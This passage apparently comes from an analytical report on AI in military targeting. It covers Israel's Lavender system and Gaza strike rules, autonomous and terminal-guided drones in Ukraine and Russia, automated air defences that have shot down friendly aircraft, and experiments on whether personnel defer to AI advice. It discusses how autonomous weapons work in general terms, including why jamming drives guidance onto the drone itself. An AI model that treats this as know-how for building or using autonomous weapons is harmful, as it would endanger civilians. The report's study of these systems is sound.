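| Reviewers catch 8 of the 10 wrong names | 92 | 90 | 462 |
| Lavender makes no mistakes | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| A strict limit allows only 20 of the strikes, each killing one other civilian | 20 | 18 | 22 |

Perfect software would reduce civilian deaths by only 12 per cent, because most of the dead are relatives and neighbours of correctly identified men. The strict limit would prevent nearly all of the civilian deaths, though 72 fighters would survive. The figure of five deaths per strike is invented, but it is close to UN figures for the first month of the war, when 6,120 of the dead came from 1,340 families, or 4.6 per family. Nobody has published how many of those families died in strikes that began with Lavender.

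If the reported limits are accurate, permissive rules therefore explain more of the harm than machine error or thin review. Commanders also decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target to bomb at home. Three of Abraham's sources said they used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones, and often destroyed the whole house. The IDF says that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that its aircraft can drop unguided bombs accurately, but even an accurate bomb kills the family if the aim is to destroy the house.

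The three explanations overlap. People chose to lower the threshold, which made the software wrong more often, and people also chose to reduce the review to a check for a male voice. Kahn and colleagues are right to point to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, but those levels aren't evidence that the review was sound.

The software still mattered because it affected how many strikes there could be. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. Without Lavender, the military would have had far fewer names to apply its permissive rules to. Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The essay is a polemic, but its central example is useful. Two days into the war, according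 to the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and told the chief of staff to bring down buildings. This also suggests a limit to the argument, since a government with that aim might have bombed Gaza heavily even without software to supply the targets.

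## Which weapons already select or attack targets without a person?

In Iran and Gaza, software proposed targets, and people then sent the missiles and bombs. Some weapons carry out more of the attack themselves, and a few have done so for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. The newer ones are cheap drones that recognise objects through a camera. Ukraine and Russia have sent them against vehicles, buildings and, by one account, soldiers.

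The table orders these weapons by how much a person still decides.

| What the person decides | What the weapon does alone | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact target | Steers itself in the last part of the flight | Ukrainian and Russian attack drones | Widespread and well documented |
| A search area and one narrow type of target | Finds a match and attacks it | Israel's Harpy, which homes on radars | Long-established capability |
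| When to switch a defence on, and whether to stop it | Detects, selects and fires | Phalanx guns on ships, Patriot missiles on land | Decades of use, including fatal errors |
| The launch and general instructions, with no part afterwards | Searches, chooses and attacks | A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian tests | A few cases, known mainly from officials and makers |

### The operator picks the target and software steers

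The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. On drones with terminal guidance, the pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. Software then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the vehicle moves or the pilot loses the video feed. Some anti-tank missiles, such as the American Javelin, have worked in a similar way since the 1990s but cost far more.

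Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, but that person may be unable to change the decision afterwards. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which mostly describes 2024, reports that the distance at which drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If the radio link has failed, nobody can turn the drone away when a cyclist stops beside the vehicle.

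Some drones also suggest which targets to mark. One is the Bumblebee, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its software identifies possible targets "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to the company quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). In *Знайшов – уразив*, a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, a speaker praises AI for seeing a target a kilometre away that the pilot might miss. A pilot who approves a target at that distance still makes the choice, but relies largely on the software's label.

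### Why jamming pushes guidance on board

A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. In open air a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is stronger by a factor of

(10,000 ÷ 100)² = 10,000

Jammers often sit on or near the vehicles they protect, so a drone's link to its operator is most likely to fail just before the drone arrives. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. The TFL-1 module, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides an FPV drone through the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde.

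Jammers can block or falsify the satellite navigation that long-range drones use. Ukraine's defence ministry says some of its drones locate themselves by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Near the target, onboard computers take over from manual guidance.

A pilot who marks a lorry before jamming cuts the drone's link has already chosen the target, so jamming alone does not require software to choose it. The pressure to let software choose comes when the link fails before anyone can see the target, or when the drone flies too far to have a reliable link. A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, though the cable limits its range and can snag.

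Ukraine also wants automation because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and because drone pilots have become prime targets. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace people in direct combat. Automated functions also shorten training, which CSIS put at between 30 minutes and a day for drones that have them.

### How many drones have it, and how often do they hit?

Terminal guidance went from rare to common in about two years. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy announced that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module would come as standard on its Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used FPV drones at the front. By October 2025 terminal guidance was standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026), and The Fourth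 Law's modules sold for around $70.

Nobody has published the share of strikes in which software steered the weapon. The clearest recent count is for the Hornet, another Perennial Autonomy weapon, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them at targets inside Russia in three months over the summer, or about 110 a day. Most used AI guidance and targeting. In 2024, Ukraine had set out to buy about 10,000 AI-equipped drones of all types.

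Published hit rates vary, and most come from people who make, sell or fly the drones. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives an early estimate, and Litnarovych reports claims by The Fourth Law's chief executive. DroneXL reports that the Bumblebee figure comes from a sales pamphlet that the New York Times obtained.

| Source | Without the software | With the software | Basis |
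|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media | 30–50% | Up to 80% | A forecast |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officers and makers |
| Litnarovych | Not given | 2 to 4 times as effective | The maker of TFL-1 |
| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 hits in 10 | First test launches of TFL-1 |
| DroneXL | Not given | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee |

If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a unit needs an average of 1 ÷ *p* drones per hit, which is about seven at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. CSIS similarly reports that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It says in its summary that the software makes success three to four times as likely. That fits only the top of its range for ordinary drones, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be a sevenfold gain. CSIS also warns that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian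 forces counted on a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

The ten hits in ten launches are encouraging but prove less than they seem to. A module with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would still produce a perfect ten about one time in 20:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The figures agree well enough that a large improvement under jamming is very likely. Its exact size is uncertain, partly because units may give the better drones to better crews or save them for harder targets. Hit rates also don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target, because a drone that follows and hits the wrong lorry still counts as a hit.

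### Weapons that hunt for radars

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is a loitering weapon: it can circle over an area while it looks for a target. Its crew sets the area and the kinds of radar signal to search for. The Harpy dives on a transmitter that matches, or destroys itself if it finds none. Nobody approves the particular radar it attacks, so it has fitted the definition of an autonomous weapon for more than 30 years.

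The Harpy has caused less alarm than camera-guided drones because it targets radar signals, and few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. A camera-guided drone searching for lorries will find many that belong to civilians. But the Harpy cannot assess proportionality either. A radar beside a hospital emits the same signal as one in an empty field, so the crew have to consider the risk to civilians when they choose the area and length of the search.

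### Defences that fire by themselves

Ships have carried automatic guns since around 1980. The American Phalanx combines a radar with a rapid-fire cannon. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and fires, while the crew only switches the mode on and watches. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away over the Red Sea. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers a mile in just over six seconds, which is too little time to brief a commander and wait for an order.

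At sea, there are usually few other objects that look like a missile heading for the ship, but errors still happen. In 1991, the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

On land, the Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its crew can let it engage automatically or require their own approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

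The two fatal cases went wrong in different ways. In the first, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, using criteria too broad for the threats in Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they chose to fire with little information beyond the computer's mistaken classification.

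The F/A-18 case is closer to a machine firing by itself. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending to wait. But the system was set to engage missiles automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a battery and the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, friendly aircraft would have set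 off about four alarms alongside the nine real ones, or nearly a third of the total.

A supervisor in that position needs time and a second source of information, and must know what the machine will do next. The Tornado's crew died because the people supervising the Patriot had too little time and too little information from a second source. The F/A-18's pilot died because the supervisors misunderstood what the Patriot would do next.

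### Interceptor drones

Ukraine is now automating small interceptor drones that can crash into Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range drones that Russia launches at its cities in large numbers. The interceptors are a cheaper defence than Patriot missiles, each of which costs far more than a Shahed. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that an AI-driven interceptor had destroyed a Shahed in Kharkiv region, with 95 per cent of the process automated from launch to impact. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the rest as a single click.

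The percentage is a poor measure of human control. An operator who looks at the picture and can refuse makes the whole decision to attack with that one click, but if the operator clicks whenever a box appears, full automation would change almost nothing except the speed.

Mistakes also matter less here than in an attack on a road or a building, because a Shahed has nobody on board. The main dangers are falling wreckage and a mistaken attack on a crewed aircraft, as happened with Patriot. Ukraine also sends helicopters and light aircraft to hunt Shaheds, so crewed aircraft may be near the targets.

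The United States is buying similar equipment. DroneLife (2026) reports a three-year Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million with Perennial Autonomy, whose products US forces deployed in the campaign against Iran. The US Army says in a photo caption that the company's Bumblebee drone "has been fielded for use as an autonomous" interceptor, although the one in the photograph was under manual control. According to the company's source, the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous", so the army may be using "autonomous" to describe only how the drone steers.

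### Are there real swarms yet?

In the technical sense, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves. If one drone finds two lorries, it might attack the first and assign the second to another drone. Many drones attacking together are not a swarm if each has its own pilot or follows its own instructions.

CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute reported that Russian and Ukrainian systems remained "primarily operator-driven" despite claims of swarm AI and full autonomy. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has developed software that coordinates a group of drones but leaves approval of strikes to a person. That person may have little time to decide. If ten drones each present a target within the same minute, one operator has an average of six seconds for each.

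Another Ukrainian company, Strategy Force Solutions, builds a "mothership" drone that carries two smaller FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and releases them near the target area. According to UNITED24 Media, the company says the FPV drones then find and strike targets by themselves, and that the system had completed its first combat missions by May 2025. Sharing a carrier does not make the two drones a swarm, since they could search separately. One drone changing its target because of what another had found would be stronger evidence of a swarm, but no public account from Ukraine describes this in combat.

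### Do Ukrainian makers leave the decision to a person?

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in March 2026 said it always left the final strike decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, said this was "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". He also gave the practical reason that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front, because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in large offensives against targets in the open.

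Following an object that a pilot has marked is much easier for software than finding one in a landscape. An experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. A drone that attacked whenever such a program reported high confidence would be dangerous. The result is old, but no published test of current Ukrainian software shows how often it picks the wrong object when it searches alone.

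The companies' statement covers only the firms that spoke to Livingstone, and the mothership's makers describe their product differently. Perennial Autonomy's position is less clear. Its source told Rozouvan that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. But in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, an interview for the Ukrainian site LB.ua, Naidonova (2026) recalls soldiers of the Khartiia brigade saying that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Both statements would be true if "without a pilot" meant only the flight after someone had marked a target.

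Its Hornet is the most important unresolved case because Ukraine uses so many. Janes, a defence publisher, lists the Hornet's optical system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment on what part AI plays in the decision to strike, and that the Ukrainian army did not reply. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the drones fly pre-programmed routes, but that operators control some of those sent against high-value targets.

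A person can choose the target when a drone flies a pre-programmed route to a fuel depot. It is less clear who chooses when Hornets hunt lorries on a road, since nobody can know before launch which lorries will be there. DroneXL reports that Ukraine has people select the targets for its deep-strike drones because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. If that policy covers the Hornet, a person marks each lorry over a working link. If it does not, Ukraine may already be using an autonomous weapon on a large scale. The public evidence does not show which is true.

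### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

The best-known early case probably has the weakest evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces retreating from Tripoli the previous year. The panel said that operators had programmed the weapons to attack without a data connection, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in that mode, or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. "Remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone controlled by a person. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu attacks only when an operator presses the button.

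A claim about Ukraine is more specific but has only one source. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. CSIS researchers interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers about the same period and concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", though they could have missed a small secret test.

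In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's former military intelligence chief, called for systems that identify targets independently and said that Ukraine "already has such developments", according to UNITED24 Media (2026). *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Fedorov, by then dismissed as minister, said in July that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not in mass production. Fedorov had championed the program and had reason to make it sound advanced, but he would also have known whether the tests took place. Nobody has reported deaths from them.

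The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and the investigators who examined the wreckage say that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and select its exact target there, most likely a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer (2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

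Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the investigators' reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Because they were not exchanging radio messages, they are also unlikely to have been a swarm. Each contained a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

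The Nvidia computer alone is weak evidence that the drone could select a target, because a drone could use one just to navigate by comparing terrain. The missing antenna is stronger evidence because it rules out a pilot choosing the target by radio during the flight, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. Only the code shows that the drone could select an object, and the public knows of the code only through Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed they were its product, but the newspaper did not photograph the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Because that drone hit a wall, no one can tell from the crash which object it had chosen, or whether it had chosen one yet.

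Even so, the evidence is much stronger than in the Libyan case because it includes a date, named victims, physical wreckage and an explanation of how the weapon worked. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in the city since May, aiming them at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. People chose those places, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have killed the same three civilians at the petrol station. The software was reportedly meant to find a tank or a pump once the drone arrived.

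## Do people defer to AI targeting advice or resist it?

According to official accounts, a person had to approve each target that software proposed in Iran and Gaza. This protects civilians only if the person follows good advice and overrules bad advice. Experiments with military personnel have had mixed results, and the largest found more resistance than deference to AI advice, although critics often assume that officers will defer.

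### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can cause two kinds of error. Psychologists call acting on a machine's wrong advice an error of commission. For example, software might mark a furniture company's warehouse as a missile store, and an officer might approve the strike even though a recent photograph shows sofas on the loading dock. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert. If software normally flags schools but misses one, an officer who relies on the flags may never look for signs of a school, such as a playground.

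*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes several possible reasons for deferring to AI advice. People save mental effort where they can, and a computer's output looks objective and precise. Following the machine may also spare an officer some guilt if the strike goes wrong, an effect they call moral buffering. They also worry that officers who leave hard decisions to software for years may lose the ability to make them.

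Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice, often begins when people see the machine make an error. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticizes legal and ethical writing on targeting for largely overlooking it, although people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. People can also accept a machine's bad advice, which is called automation bias, and correcting one bias doesn't necessarily cause or correct the other. For example, the same officer could accept wrong labels on buildings and reject correct warnings about civilians.

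The standard military example of rejecting a machine's output is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. But according to the US Navy's inquiry, Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter, so they may have misread the data rather than distrusted it. Crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 relied too much on the machine, whereas the passengers on Flight 655 would probably have lived if the Vincennes crew had relied more on Aegis.

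### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study is *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026 by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants judged possible strikes using intelligence from either the software or human analysts. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers suggest that personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer people because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable for its errors.

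Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on a human officer's intelligence than on the software's, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary doesn't give the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how much it matters.

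The comparison is also between two sources of advice, so it doesn't show how critically participants treated either. If they approved 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 70 per cent of those the software proposed, that would count as algorithm aversion, even though they would have accepted most of the software's proposals. Whether they should have accepted that many depends on how many were sound.

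More detailed information removed the gap, according to Shereshevsky. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, says only that features explaining the software's recommendations "reduced" the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter on Schneier's post says the explanations appeared in the second experiment, as three items of source data for each strike. If so, the people who saw explanations and the people who didn't were in different experiments, which makes it harder to be sure that the explanations caused the change.

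According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. This report is second-hand, but it suggests that approval depends on more than trust in the software, since an officer who wants revenge may accept a weak recommendation whether it comes from software or a person.

### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

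Kahn and colleagues used a task with right answers, so they could measure whether people followed bad advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The last five were harder. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether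 the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

The paper contains several different rates, which are easy to confuse.

| What the rate measures | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, in all rounds with advice from an AI or a person | 23% | 14% |
| "Switching rate" in the paper's text, which doesn't specify the rounds it covers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
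| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same error, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (estimated by a statistical model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures are about half as large as those in the last row because they include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. By either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features themselves.

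Even 8.3 per cent understates the pull of bad advice, since it could only mislead people whose first answer was right. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, the AI talked cadets out of a correct answer in about

0.083 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent of the cases where it could have, and the public in about 35 per cent. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

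The public's practice score was barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the gap between the public and the cadets might come from skill at the task rather than attitudes to AI. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. But the cadets were also future officers, all attended one American academy, and took the test three years later. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

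Their figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. They report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. For cadets, that is 229 rejections in 516 rounds. The 516 is about what one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

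The AI was right in about half of those, or 258 rounds, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. That is implausible, because cadets usually got the answer right by themselves and would then have agreed with correct advice. The count seems to treat everyone who kept their answer as having rejected the advice, even those whose answer already matched it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about following bad advice, but little about how often people resist good advice.

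Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The public responded little to either description. In this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, although the cadets' response would have been sensible if the description had been accurate. A company's unsupported claim about testing might sway an officer in the same way.

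### To shoot or hold fire

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips carried labels made to look like the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

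The labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers thought the clips might have been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with new participants. The labels again made no significant difference. But this round had only 27 participants, each judging six clips from each of two series, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one series, people did somewhat worse without a label, a result that fell just short of statistical significance.

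In the researchers' model, trainees shown a clear clip with a wrong label made the right decision an estimated 94 per cent of the time when a stranger in military clothing walked out of a cabin carrying a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he carried an unusually shaped camera. At that rate, they shot about two-thirds of the people holding the camera. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If real gunners ignored correct labels in the same way, they could kill a photographer whom the software had correctly identified as harmless.

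The trainees may have ignored the labels for several reasons. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves. Many said they stopped trusting the software once they noticed its first mistake. Some found the clips too slow to create urgency, and the researchers suspect that people in more of a hurry would have relied on the labels more.

### Advice that people cannot check

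People deferred much more in a simulated drone-strike experiment at an American university, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 135 participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and they heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire a missile.

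The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision on whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before the advice and 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed.

People did not give way blindly, though. If they had been just as likely to abandon right answers as wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen further, to

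(0.721 × 0.417) + (0.279 × 0.583) ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent. They were more likely to change an answer that was wrong, and those who stood firm had been more confident at the start. They were also less likely to reverse a judgement that the image showed civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to a person just as often. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and civilians. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

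Nearly half the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Some may have had second thoughts regardless of the advice, and the study had no group that reconsidered without advice to compare them with. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the robot's influence and the person's. Still, both advisers seem to have influenced the cadets considerably, even on a question about values rather than facts.

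The experiments differ in what participants could see. Australian trainees watched the stranger throughout the clip and ignored the labels. Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to rely on, and often deferred to the AI. An officer at headquarters, who can't see inside the warehouse, is usually in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants.

The Israeli experiment doesn't necessarily conflict with this. People may rely heavily on any advice they can't check and still give a machine's advice somewhat less weight than a person's. No single experiment has tested both ideas with military personnel, and the existing studies used very different tasks, so this reading is only plausible.

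### How far do the experiments apply to real targeting?

Researchers can't easily recreate months of war, even with a difficult task. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither can show how an officer behaves at the end of a night shift. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the hurried checks reported in Gaza to a likely mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce and approve many targets. That explanation is reasonable, but the available testimony doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

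Time pressure is another likely cause of deference. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, argues that review becomes a formality as the interval between detection and strike shrinks. Critics similarly warned at a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn and colleagues imposed time limits on every participant, so their experiment can't show how much more people would defer when rushed.

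A system that is usually right may be harder to supervise than the ones in these experiments. The AI advisers in the Kahn and Holbrook experiments were right about half the time, while a fielded system might be right 95 times in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. People check an accurate system less because they rarely find mistakes when they do.

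Reviewers' greater trust in better software can cancel out its benefit. To use invented numbers, suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and its wary reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20. An improved version gets only 40 wrong, but reviewers now trust it and catch just 15, leaving 25. To know whether this was happening, an armed force would need to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch as well as how many its software makes.

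The Australian trainees lost trust after one mistake, when they could see that the label did not match what the stranger was holding. After an airstrike on a house, however, staff may never learn whether the dead man was a fighter. If nobody tells them about mistakes, they may keep trusting the system more than they should.

Laboratory results are particularly hard to apply to Gaza because of command pressure. Participants in the experiments could accept or reject each piece of advice. In Gaza, officers said the military had permitted them to adopt Lavender's lists with hardly any checking, and one reportedly took 20 seconds over a check. An officer could have followed this policy while privately distrusting the software. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather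 than with an individual's automation bias. Short checks therefore don't prove that officers trusted the software, and the Israeli experiment doesn't show that the checks were adequate.

Algorithm aversion also depends on knowing that an algorithm is involved. Israeli commanders whose reports didn't show which findings came from software and which from human intelligence couldn't single out the software's findings for extra scepticism.

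Errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system didn't flag it, remain the largest gap in this research. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test for them because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Much of the danger in targeting comes from what nobody flags. Since the Minab strike, Maven has been able to flag possible civilian buildings, so it now matters a great deal how carefully officers examine the buildings it doesn't flag, which none of these experiments measured.

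### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Of the interface measures, showing people the evidence behind a recommendation has the most direct support from military research. In the Israeli study, more detail removed the preference for human advice. This reduces aversion to AI advice, but it would be dangerous if a convincing explanation raised approval of wrong targets as much as right ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research, mostly outside the military, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

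The same review found more promise in designs that make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For the warehouse, that could mean requiring the officer to find a recent source that isn't based on the old database entry, rather than showing the officer a longer explanation of why the software selected the building. This check takes time, and militaries usually buy the software to work faster.

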